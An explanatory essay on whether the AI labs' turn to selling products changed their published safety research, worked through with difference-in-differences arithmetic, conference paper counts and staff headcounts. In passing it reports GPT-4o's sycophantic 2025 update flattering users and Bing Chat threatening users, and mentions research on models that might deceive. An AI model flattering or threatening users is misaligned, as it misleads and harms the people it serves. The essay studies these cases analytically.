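# Did selling products change AI safety research, or did the whole field grow? Separating the two after 2022

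## The question, the labs' turn to products, and how difference-in-differences works

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Some of it develops training methods that keep a model acting as its developers intend, some studies what happens inside neural networks, and much of it involves attacking models to see how they fail. Universities, nonprofit institutes and companies publish this research. The companies include the frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

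Between 2019 and 2023, all three labs became product businesses, though by different routes. *Commercialization* here means a lab's turn to selling products built on its models, along with the resulting changes in staff, priorities and secrecy. Published safety research grew sharply around the same time. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted 34 safety papers at ten AI conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025.

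The labs' products may have paid for the safety research, or they may have crowded some of it out. But nearly everything else that could have raised safety output rose in the same years. The public discovered chatbots, funders put in new money, and the models became capable enough to worry about and to study. AI research as a whole also grew. The ten conferences in Silva's count accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. So the labs would almost certainly have published more safety research in 2025 than in 2020 even if they had never sold anything. That part of the rise is *field-wide growth*, and the question is what remains after subtracting it. Answering it means comparing what the labs published with what they would have published without products, which nobody can observe.

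### When each lab turned to products

OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit and changed its legal form before it had anything to sell. On 11 March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit, in which the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. It made the change because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) wrote in the same announcement that it was developing new technologies, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only once it had created safe general AI.

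That hope lasted fifteen months, until OpenAI opened an API on 11 June 2020. The API let other companies' software send text to its language model GPT-3 and get text back. When it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft that September, OpenAI (2020) called the API its first commercial product. The date it became commercial is slightly uncertain, because according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) the service began as a free two-month private beta. ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022, also free at first. OpenAI (2022) presented it as a "research preview" and the latest in a series of releases going back to GPT-3. By then OpenAI had had a commercial product for almost two and a half years. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a further legal change, in which the for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh its mission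 along with its shareholders' interests.

Anthropic's turn to products is easier to date but harder to use in a difference-in-differences comparison. The company trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. The general release came on 14 March 2023, though Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) mentions that Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo had already worked with Claude for some months in a closed trial. A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic dates from 2021, which leaves about two years before the release to compare against. The company was still hiring its first researchers in those years, so its output would have climbed steeply whether or not it sold anything.

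Google is hard to divide into periods before and after products, because it always had them. In a note to staff in April 2023, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that Google had been an "AI-first" company since 2016 and had already used AI to improve Search, YouTube and Gmail. But the position of DeepMind, the research lab inside Google's parent company Alphabet, did change. When ChatGPT appeared, DeepMind had decided to hold back its own chatbot, Sparrow, for security reasons, and Google's LaMDA was in a test environment, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported at the time. On 20 April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Brain, the AI team of Google Research. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2023) promised "the next generation of AI breakthroughs and products" and gave a vice-president of product a seat in the leadership group. Alba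 and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, called the merger Google's latest move to keep from falling behind in the AI race. A year later, in Google's *Building for our AI future*, Pichai announced a further consolidation of the company's AI teams.

Brain's researchers published under Google's name before the April 2023 merger and under Google DeepMind's afterwards. A count of papers under the DeepMind name will therefore jump after the merger even if the researchers publish no more than before, unless the analyst includes Brain's papers in the earlier years.

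These dates span four years, so no single cutoff suits all three labs. A cutoff at the end of 2022 puts two and a half years of OpenAI's sales in its "before" period, and a cutoff in June 2020 falls before Anthropic existed. Giving each lab its own date is better, but the labs' changes are then measured over different periods. OpenAI's "after" period begins in a quiet year for AI, and Anthropic's begins in the middle of a boom.

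### What could have changed

The simplest outcome is the number of safety papers a lab publishes, its *safety output*. This number depends heavily on which papers count as safety. Silva used a narrow definition, roughly the work of aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put research on the reliability of ordinary models in a different category. Under that definition, safety made up 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023 and 6.4% in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, used a broader definition at an overlapping set of conferences and found about 9% in 2022 and 12% in 2025. The share roughly quadrupled in two years under Silva's definition and rose by about a third in three years under the broader one. Silva acknowledges this and describes the definition as a design choice.

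The analyst also has to decide how to credit a paper shared between institutions. If one lab researcher writes a paper with four university researchers, the lab gets credit for one paper under a whole count and a fifth of a paper under a *fractional count*, which credits each institution with its share of the authors.

Another possible outcome measure is the *safety share*, the fraction of a lab's publications that are about safety. As a measure of priorities, it has the advantage of allowing for the lab's growth, but it depends as much on the papers a lab holds back as on the ones it publishes. Anthropic stated in *Core views on AI safety* that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research (work that makes models better at tasks in general) because it does not want to speed up AI progress. Its safety share is therefore high by policy. The share would also rise at a lab that withheld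 other research to protect its products. If that lab published 20 safety papers out of 100 in one year and 20 out of 50 a few years later, its share would double from 20% to 40% with no increase in safety papers.

A count of papers also misses safety research that a lab does but never publishes. When it launched the API, OpenAI (2020) described a mandatory review of each proposed application before it could go live, with questions about how risky the application was and who would use it. This work was meant to prevent harm and didn't have to lead to a paper. The count would also miss anything Anthropic learned from Claude in 2022 and didn't publish. A lab could therefore do more safety work after its turn to products but publish less of it, and a count of papers couldn't distinguish it from a lab that had lost interest in safety.

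There are four main views of what happened. The first is that safety research grew everywhere and the labs kept pace with the field. The second is that products enlarged the labs' safety research, because revenue paid for it and researchers could see how models fail in real use. The third is that products cut or redirected that research, as labs moved people onto whatever they were selling and became more secretive about it. The fourth is that nobody can separate the effect of products from everything else with the data now available.

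OpenAI took the optimistic side from the start, writing in 2020 that commercializing the technology "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts". The company gave this reason on the day it began selling the technology, so it should be read with caution, but one could look for evidence that sales revenue funds safety research.

### Subtracting one change from another

Subtracting the number of safety papers a lab published before it sold products from the number it published afterwards gives a bad estimate of the effect of selling products. The difference also includes the effects of everything else that happened in between. Comparing the lab with universities only in the later period is no better, because the two differed in size and interests all along.

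*Difference-in-differences* joins these two poor comparisons into one that can be good. It takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change over the same period in a *comparison group*, whose job is to stand in for what the affected group would have done otherwise. With $L$ for the labs' safety papers and $C$ for the comparison group's,

$$\text{effect} = (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}).$$

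The same formula in another order is perhaps more revealing:

$$\text{effect} = L_{\text{after}} - \big[\,L_{\text{before}} + (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})\,\big].$$

The term in square brackets is a guess at where the labs would have ended up if they hadn't turned to products. It adds the comparison group's change to the labs' starting point. Fixed differences between the groups cancel out, and so does anything that moved both by the same amount.

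*Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the arithmetic with real data. Xu and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT had improved the English of scientific abstracts. They collected 1,869 papers by 501 first authors from before and after its release and scored the abstracts out of 100 with Grammarly. The average for authors at institutions in non-English-speaking countries rose from 85.98 to 87.45, a gain of 1.47 points. Some of that gain might have happened without ChatGPT, since people's English improves with practice. Xu and colleagues therefore used authors from English-speaking countries as the comparison group, reasoning that they had less use for the tool. Their average rose from 87.90 to 88.25, a gain of 0.35. Subtracting this from the first group's gain gives an estimated ChatGPT effect of 1.12 points. (Xu and colleagues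 also used a regression version of the method, which follows the same logic.) The English-speaking group's higher scores throughout don't affect the result, because the calculation uses only the changes.

### Papers or proportions

Safety paper counts are harder to compare than Grammarly scores because the groups differ so much in size. In an invented example, a lab goes from 10 safety papers a year to 30 while universities together go from 100 to 250.

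| | Before | After | Change in papers | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 10 | 30 | +20 | 3.0 |
| Universities | 100 | 250 | +150 | 2.5 |

The same data can give a negative or a positive estimate, depending on whether we compare growth in papers or in proportions. The estimate in papers is $20 - 150 = -130$, which suggests that products greatly reduced the lab's safety research. But the lab's output tripled while the universities' output grew by a factor of 2.5. The ratio of the two factors is 1.2, so the lab published 20% more than it would have at the universities' rate of growth.

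The two calculations differ in what they put into the square bracket. Counting in papers, the lab should have added 150 papers as the universities did and ended at 160. In proportions it should have multiplied its output by 2.5 and ended at 25. Any lab that finishes with more than 25 papers and fewer than 160 will look as if products had hurt its safety research on the first calculation and helped it on the second. That is an enormous range, and it is not a quirk of these numbers. The two guesses coincide only if

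$$L_{\text{before}} + (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}) = L_{\text{before}} \times \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}},$$

and a line or two of algebra reduces this to $(L_{\text{before}} - C_{\text{before}})(C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}) = 0$. Either the groups started level or the comparison group did not change at all. Neither is remotely true of a lab and the world's universities.

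Econometricians have long known that the choice of scale matters. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of recent work on the method, warns that if two groups would have moved in parallel in plain numbers, they generally would not have done so in logarithms, which measure proportional change, and vice versa. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) shows that the choice of scale stops mattering exactly when the parallel movement holds for the entire distribution of outcomes, not just their average. Randomly assigning the treatment is the clearest way to meet that condition, but no one randomly assigned AI labs to sell products.

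For groups this unequal, proportions seem more sensible than counts. Comparing counts means assuming that a lab with 10 papers a year would have added 150 without products, which is hard to believe. Counts are more plausible if the lab is compared with the average university. If the 100 university papers came from ten universities with ten papers each, the average university went from 10 to 25, an increase of 15, compared with the lab's 20. The estimate is then +5, which has the same sign as the proportional estimate, as it must when both start at the same level.

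But proportions are also unreliable when the starting number is small. If the lab had initially published 12 safety papers, its growth factor would have been exactly 2.5 and the apparent benefit of products would have vanished. With 13, the effect would have looked negative. The positive result therefore depends on whether two or three borderline early papers were classified as safety research.

### What has to be true for the subtraction to work

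The main assumption, called *parallel trends*, is that without commercialization both groups would have changed by the same number of papers or by the same proportion, depending on the calculation. Nobody can observe what would have happened without commercialization, so the evidence for this assumption is always indirect. The usual check is whether the groups were already moving together in the years before the change.

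Safari and Babaei (2026), in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, show the limits of that check. They took 13,847 articles from 44 journals and measured each article's novelty by how far its abstract lay from recent work in the field. After 2022, the novelty of articles from outside the English-dominant countries fell by 0.176 standard deviations relative to articles from inside them. Before that, the gap between the groups had differed from its 2022 level by only 0.003 in 2020 and −0.004 in 2021. Safari and Babaei still leave the cause of the later change open, because ChatGPT was available to both groups, there was no record of who used it, and two earlier years are too few to reveal a slow drift.

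Their caution applies even more to the labs. Anthropic has barely two years of data in the "before" period. Safety papers were also so rare then (34 in 2020 across the ten conferences in Silva's count) that any one lab's trend consists of a few papers, and a few more or fewer would change its direction. The survey of the method describes some partial remedies. An analyst can assume parallel trends only between groups that are similar in measured ways, such as size or topic, or can calculate how far from parallel the trends would have to be to change the conclusion. Both are worth doing, but neither can supply the missing years of data.

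The second requirement is *no anticipation*, meaning that the labs must not have begun to change before the date that divides before from after. This is doubtful for OpenAI, which restructured to attract investors fifteen months before it had a product, and for Anthropic, whose partners were trying Claude months before its release. If a lab moves people from safety research to launch preparations before the dividing date, its "before" count is too low and its later growth looks larger than it should. In the invented example, losing two papers this way would account for the entire benefit.

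Publication delays also blur the cutoff date, because a paper that appears in 2023 may report work from 2022. When Safari and Babaei moved their cutoff from 2023 to 2024, their estimate shrank from −0.176 to −0.137. Xu and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using preprints, which physicists post as soon as they finish writing. Preprints should help with studying the labs too, if they can be found.

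Finally, the comparison group has to be free of *spillover*, meaning any effect that the labs' commercialization has on the comparison group itself. The universities may not meet this condition. The 2020 API announcement mentions an academic access programme with tens of thousands of applicants and first results from the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. ChatGPT later gave every researcher with a browser a model to test for weaknesses. Suppose that 50 of the universities' 150 additional papers in the invented example exist only because the labs put their models on the market. Without the products, universities would have gone from 100 papers to 200. The estimate in papers then rises from −130 to −80, and in proportions the lab's advantage grows from 20% to 50%. This kind of spillover makes products look worse for the labs' own safety research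 than they were. Spillover can also make the labs' growth look more impressive than it was, if they used their revenue to hire safety researchers away from universities and so reduced the comparison group's growth.

### Confounders and mediators

Even after a careful subtraction, an analyst must decide which other influences to remove. Suppose we want to know whether owning a dog makes people fitter. Retired people have more time to keep a dog and to exercise, so dog owners may be fitter than other people even if owning a dog has no effect on fitness. Retirement is a *confounder* here because it affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, which can make one appear to affect the other. A sensible study would remove its influence, for instance by comparing retired owners with retired non-owners.

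Dog owners also go for walks, and the walks are how having a dog makes them fitter. Walking is therefore a *mediator*, something the cause brings about and through which it acts. Comparing owners only with people who walk just as much would remove part of the effect we want to measure. The difference in fitness would probably disappear, and we would wrongly conclude that dogs make no difference.

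Both mistakes are easy to make with the labs. More capable models sell better and give safety researchers more to study, so capability may raise both sales and safety output without either causing the other. Difference-in-differences removes this confounder only if it affected the labs and the comparison group equally, and outsiders rarely have the same access to the newest models as the people who train them. Hiring is more likely to be a mediator. If product revenue lets a lab double its safety team, and the team publishes twice as much, the number of papers per researcher stays the same. Anyone who compares the labs on that measure will wrongly conclude that products had no effect, because it divides out the hiring that product revenue paid for.

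Public attention is harder to classify because its role differs between the labs. ChatGPT, an OpenAI product, created much of the attention AI has received since. Any effect of that attention on OpenAI's safety research is therefore partly an effect of the company's own commercialization, and the analysis shouldn't control for it. Anthropic had no public product when this attention began, so it came from outside the company. It could have encouraged Anthropic both to open Claude to customers in March 2023 and to publish more on safety, which makes it a confounder that the analysis should control for in Anthropic's case.

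## The view that safety research grew everywhere and the labs kept pace

This view holds that the labs' safety output rose because the whole field grew, and that products had little to do with it. If university researchers, who had no products to sell, increased their safety output as fast as OpenAI did, then OpenAI's products are not needed to explain its increase. There is a great deal of evidence that the field grew, but much less that the labs grew at the same rate.

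### Safety papers at three conferences

The most useful yearly counts come from a 2026 classification of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assigned each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract: safety, in the sense of misalignment and risks from frontier models; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2%.

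| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Growth in safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 189% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 19% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 55% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 110% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 266% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 101% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | not comparable |

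The conferences more than doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, but that growth explains little of the rise in safety papers. If safety papers had kept their 2022 share of just under 1%, the 2025 conferences would have had about 118 of them instead of 744. Most of the increase came from a change in what researchers worked on, or at least in what they wrote in their abstracts.

Most of these researchers had no visible tie to the established safety world. A second search checked each paper's first page and acknowledgements for a list of labs, safety organizations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did. Papers with a link rose by 145 and papers without one by 800, which is about 85% of the increase. The search misses roughly a tenth of affiliations, by its makers' estimate, but correcting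 for that would raise the linked share in 2026 only from 16% to about 17%.

The best evidence for the field-wide view is that about 800 papers in a single year came from people who, as far as their papers show, neither work at a lab nor take money from a safety funder. The labs' revenue didn't pay their salaries, and no product team could have moved them off safety work.

### Before and after ChatGPT

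Safety research was also growing well before ChatGPT. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reports that safety articles grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, with about 30,000 published over the period. AI research in general grew by 121% over the same years, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Safety's share of AI research therefore nearly doubled, but was still only about 2%. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic literature review, also found publications increasing from 2016 and attributed this partly to the spread of deep learning.

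The 315% figure covers research on robustness, explainability and biased data as well as alignment, so a paper on why an image classifier fails in fog could count. ETO built its classifier by labelling papers with simple rules and then training a model on those labels, and it lists year of publication among the clues the rules could use. If the rules treated later papers as more likely to be about safety, which would be a sensible way to sort them, they also built some growth into the count. The period ends in 2022, when OpenAI had been selling access to its models for over two years, so the figure is evidence of growth before ChatGPT but not of growth entirely before commercialization.

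Safety papers at the three conferences clearly grew faster after 2022, by an average of 149% a year from 2022 to 2025, compared with 75% a year from 2019 to 2022. The 75% is a high estimate of earlier growth because it starts from only 9 papers in 2019. Starting from the 26 papers of 2020 gives 36% a year. If growth had continued at 36% or 75% a year, the 2025 conferences would have had 120 or 256 safety papers, respectively.

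The simplest version of the view, in which an old trend continued, is wrong. By 2025, there were roughly three times as many safety papers as expected from even the more generous trend. The broader view is still defensible because most of the acceleration happened outside the labs. But its defenders must explain what caused the acceleration, and one obvious candidate, ChatGPT, is a lab's product.

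The acceleration is much harder to see under ETO's broad definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives growth of 312% for 2018–2023, almost the same as in the five years ending in 2022. The two periods overlap from 2018 to 2022, so if the underlying data are comparable, safety research grew about as fast in 2023 as it had in 2018. That inference is weak, because ETO describes an especially big jump in 2023 and updated its data between the two estimates. Still, both figures work out at about 33% a year, far below 149%.

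The gap most likely arose because research on aligning and securing large language models boomed, while older work on robustness and explainability grew more steadily. Language models were taking up more of AI research generally. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that the number of articles about them grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024. The definition of safety research therefore makes a large difference to how the labs compare with the field. A lab whose safety output grew tenfold between 2022 and 2025 would be far ahead of the broad count but behind the conference count, which grew more than fifteenfold.

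ETO's newest figures, for 2019–2024, also support the claim that safety research grew everywhere. Nine countries appear in ETO's tables of leading producers for both safety articles and AI articles as a whole, and safety grew faster than AI in all nine. Safety articles increased by 365% in China, 139% in Germany and 66% in the United States, while AI articles as a whole increased by 119%, 43% and 35%. The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, yet its safety research grew more slowly than that of any other country in the top ten. It started from a high base, and the figures cover only English-language articles. But if the labs had driven the growth mainly through their own staff and their neighbours, one would expect safety research to have grown faster in the United States than elsewhere. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten companies with the most safety articles,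 even though the tenth company had only 76 of the roughly 56,000 published worldwide.

### The forecast that missed

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. It estimates that another 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy, up from 100.

The 2022 estimate included a forecast of 484 technical researchers in 2025, based on an exponential curve fitted to the numbers since 2000. The actual count for 2025 was 620, corrected to 604 after a reader noticed that one organization was listed twice. The forecast may not show how large the field would have been without the shock of ChatGPT, so the difference of 120 people may not be the effect of that shock.

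The curve can't support that conclusion. It gave only about 200 researchers for 2022, when the direct count was 277. Applying the curve's growth rate of 28% a year to the 277 gives 581 for 2025, within 4% of the 604. Most of the gap between the curve and the count in 2025 therefore comes from the gap that already existed in 2022.

The 2025 list also includes several organizations that existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier list, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20 people), the research centre Constellation (18) and Sharon Li's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (10). These three account for 48 people, two-fifths of the gap. Some of those people may have joined after 2022, and a catch-all entry in the earlier list may have covered a few. But part of the apparent growth must come from people who were already there but hadn't been counted. One reader pointed out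 that the estimate for 2016 had been revised from under 50 researchers to over 100, and suggested that the current figure might be too low by a similar margin.

Some of that upward revision comes from a change in method. The 2022 version assumed that each organization grew steadily from its founding to its present size, whereas the 2025 version gives each organization its present size from the start, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. The new curve's lower growth rate, 21% a year, is therefore not evidence that the field slowed down. The size of each organization is also an intuitive guess based on team pages, LinkedIn and publications.

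The headcounts give some support to the field-wide view: the number of people at safety organizations roughly doubled in three years, about as fast as the old growth rate implied. Over the same period, however, the number of safety papers at the three conferences grew more than 15-fold. Some of the difference comes from researchers the headcounts leave out, such as someone who studies chatbot failures in an ordinary computer science department. But the difference is so large that the paper counts may be unreliable.

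### Whether the rise in papers is real

A language model that reads only titles and abstracts will misclassify some papers, but a constant error rate can't produce a boom. If the model wrongly labelled one ordinary paper in 500 as safety, about 5 of the 9 safety papers it found in 2019 would be false, but only about 23 of the 744 in 2025, or 3%. Removing them would make the growth steeper. If the model missed the same fraction of real safety papers every year, the growth factor would not change.

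The errors could create false growth only if they changed over time, which is plausible because the model applied a 2026 idea of safety to papers from 2019. It could easily have classed a 2019 paper as reliability because of its older vocabulary, even if the paper had much the same aim as a later safety paper. The early counts would then be too low and the growth too steep.

In Silva's count of ten conferences, safety made up 0.5% of papers in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025. The shares at the three conferences were similar, at 0.7% and 6.1%. Two separate counts would be unlikely to agree this closely if the labelling were haphazard. But both used a narrow definition of safety, so both could undercount older work.

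The choice of venues is a more serious problem. Conference counts leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. If safety researchers used to post their results online and later began sending them to conferences, the count would rise even if they did no more research. The growth in papers linked to safety organizations and funders may reflect such a shift. Those papers increased thirtyfold, from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026, while the staff of those organizations, at 28% a year, would have grown less than sixfold. Five papers is a tiny base, but the gap is wide. ETO's database covers a wider range of publications than three conferences, though ETO's *Documentation* warns that companies may never write up some of their research.

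Researchers may also have relabelled existing work as safety once the word became fashionable. Ethics is the natural source for such work, but Silva's figures suggest that little of it came from there. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. If researchers had relabelled many ethics papers as safety, that share should have fallen.

Research on reliability and robustness is a likelier source. Safety's share in the broader count in *Brainrot* rose by about three percentage points between 2022 and 2025, while the narrow share at the three conferences rose by five. If the broad category contains the narrow one, the rest of it must have lost about two points. This is only suggestive, because the two counts used different classifiers and different sets of conferences. Some of the shift will be a real change of subject, by researchers who stopped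 trying to fool image classifiers and started attacking chatbots, and some will be the same work described in new terms. If academics relabelled their work more than lab researchers did, the field's measured growth is inflated, and the labs will seem to have lagged when they hadn't.

### Whether the labs kept pace

The labs may well have kept pace with the rest of the field, although by these estimates they grew more slowly. Between 2022 and 2025, the estimated number of technical safety researchers rose from 20 to 30 at DeepMind and from 15 to 40 at Anthropic, but fell from 20 to 15 at OpenAI. The three labs together grew 55%, from 55 to 85, while everyone else grew 134%, from 222 to 519. But the plausible range for OpenAI in 2022 was 5 to 50, and a reader put Google DeepMind's 2025 team at more than 40. Organizations newly added to the list also increased only the count outside the labs.

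*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, all taken from the labs' own websites. A language model judged from the titles which were about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic, with wide margins of error for all three. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate site that the count left out, so even the direction of Anthropic's trend is doubtful.

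Growth in the number of safety papers is a fairer way to compare Anthropic with the field than growth in the safety share. The safety share at the three conferences rose sixfold between 2022 and 2025, which was possible because it started at 1%. A lab that starts with half of its publications on safety can at most double its share.

If better data showed the labs' safety papers growing exactly as fast as the field's, their growth would need no special explanation, but products could still have affected it. For example, revenue might have paid for twenty extra papers while secrecy held back twenty others. Or the labs' output might have grown faster than the field's without products, since they already had safety teams and the newest models when the subject took off. In that case, products would have reduced the number of safety papers the labs published.

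Products may also have caused part of the field's acceleration after 2022, which makes their effect harder to isolate. Suppose a lab published 4 safety papers in 2022 and grew at the same rate as the three conferences, reaching 62 in 2025. Subtracting the field's growth gives a product effect of zero. But if the acceleration came entirely from the labs' products, the right comparison is the field's earlier trend of 75% a year, which would have taken the lab to only 21 papers. The effect would then be 41 papers, or two-thirds of the lab's safety papers that year. The lab's keeping pace with the field is therefore compatible with an effect of zero, 41 papers or anything in between.

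## The view that selling products enlarged safety research

On this view, the labs would have done less safety research if they had never sold anything. OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued for this view, and outside analysts have added other reasons. Together they describe four mechanisms. Revenue pays for safety staff and computing power. Customers want models that follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Public use exposes failures that laboratory tests miss. Regulation, liability and reputation give companies a reason to do safety work that others can see. Each mechanism should affect the published record differently, so the record can support some of them and not others.

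### Revenue and the cost of large models

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic wrote that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Large models are expensive, so a lab needs a great deal of money to study them. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave, calls commercial success "central to our mission" because it allows research on frontier models. OpenAI had also justified the API as a source of funding.

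Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that some safety research, such as improving methods for interpreting neural networks, doesn't require access to the largest models. The argument can still be right about other topics.

A lab can spend revenue on anything, so if revenue is what matters, safety output should rise across all topics, including those that interest no customer, and rise most at the labs that sell most. The available numbers don't fit this well. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, a Fortune profile (Kahn, 2025), reports that Anthropic grew from fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 to about 2,300 two years later, and that it was hiring large numbers of salespeople and support engineers as well as researchers. Its total staff therefore grew more than elevenfold in two years, while its technical safety staff grew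 less than threefold in three years, according to the rough headcounts in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The same headcounts show a fall in technical safety staff at OpenAI, a much larger business. They leave out computing power, which may be most of what the revenue buys, but they don't suggest that revenue flows steadily into safety teams.

One objection to this view is that investors might have paid for the same research without any products. Anthropic's sales didn't cover its costs. According to Kahn, the company was on course to spend $2.8 billion more than it took in during 2025, and it told investors that it expected to break even in 2028. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn that the founders started without knowing how or when they would make money, yet someone was already paying for the company's safety research before it had anything to sell.

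The objection works for those early years but is hard to extend to the later ones. Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic and made Claude available to its own cloud customers. It would be unlikely to do this for a lab that never intended to sell anything. OpenAI's investors also had sales in mind from early on. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, before the API existed, OpenAI wrote that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus". TechTalks reported that OpenAI planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercializing it.

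Most of the investment is therefore a mediator between products and research, because the prospect of products attracted the money that paid for the research. But if money invested in expectation of sales was already paying for safety research at OpenAI in 2019 or at Anthropic in 2021, a comparison that starts with the first sale will underestimate the effect of products.

### What customers will pay for

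Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it emphasized products too much. According to Kahn, Amodei then found "synergies" between safety research and selling to businesses. A bank wants a chatbot that follows instructions, seldom invents facts and doesn't reveal company secrets, which overlaps with what safety researchers want. An executive at the software company Salesforce told Kahn that its customers in finance and health care had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than competing models. OpenAI's review of its first two years of selling access to its models likewise reported that basic safety research significantly improved their commercial usefulness.

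All this is better evidence that safety research helps a lab to sell than that selling led the labs to do more of it. Kahn himself attributes Claude's success with businesses largely to its performance on tasks they care about, above all programming. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under intense commercial pressure and that its safety work made things harder (Fortune, 2026).

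Both of Amodei's statements can be true if customers reward only some kinds of safety research. They will pay for a model that follows instructions, but probably not for a study of whether a future model might try to acquire power. In that case, selling products should have increased research on commercially useful topics and done little for the rest. Amodei also argues that selling to businesses gives a company better incentives than selling to consumers, whose attention it may try to hold with addictive products. If he is right, the effect should be larger at Anthropic than at OpenAI, which had 800 million weekly users when Kahn wrote.

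### Failures that appear only in use

OpenAI has relied most heavily on the argument that a lab learns about safety by releasing its models. In its two-year review, it wrote that people had misused the API in ways other than those it had feared most, and that real use had exposed weaknesses in existing tests. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states as a principle that the company should learn by releasing models gradually, because it can't predict every problem from theory or in the laboratory.

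A good statistical reason to believe part of this view is that a product's users will encounter rare failures more often than staff could in any practical amount of testing. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of every million. A laboratory that tests it on 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure at all. If 500 million people each have one conversation with it in a week, the failure will happen about 500 times.

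But the best-known example was not a one-in-a-million event. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised more evaluations and more testing by users before release. In a longer account, it acknowledged that its staff had discussed the risk for some time, that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, and that it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reads this as a sign that OpenAI released the update too early. A fairly ordinary laboratory test might have caught the problem.

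A more recent case suggests that a lab can learn from use without selling anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which OpenAI gave to a limited number of its own staff. They saw failures that existing tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these tests made it behave more safely in actual use. A lab without products could have done the same, although without customers it would have seen fewer rare failures and less deliberate misuse.

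If deployment drives research, papers on a problem should appear soon after the problem shows up in a product, and the labs, which can see how people use their models, should often publish before outsiders. Counting papers is a poor way to check this, because much of what OpenAI learned in these cases went into tests, monitoring and training.

### Regulation, liability and reputation

Delaney and colleagues make the fullest case that outside pressure gives companies an incentive to do safety research. They argue that a good safety record helps a company attract customers and skilled staff, and that a public failure can hurt it. They cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users soon after launch. Regulators are also beginning to require evidence of safety. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, calls for evaluations of general-purpose models, which gives companies a reason to develop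 evaluations that regulators will accept.

These pressures should mostly increase work that outsiders can see and understand, such as safety evaluations and published commitments. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, fits this pattern. The number of evaluation papers should also rise around the time new rules come in.

However, the same pressures can discourage research. Delaney and colleagues point out that when a company studies how its models might deceive people, it creates evidence that it knew of the danger, which may make a court more likely to find it negligent if something goes wrong. Companies may also fear that better methods for interpreting models would hasten rules requiring their use. Even where the pressures produce more research, it may not be very good, since a company has reason to design evaluations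 that its own models will pass.

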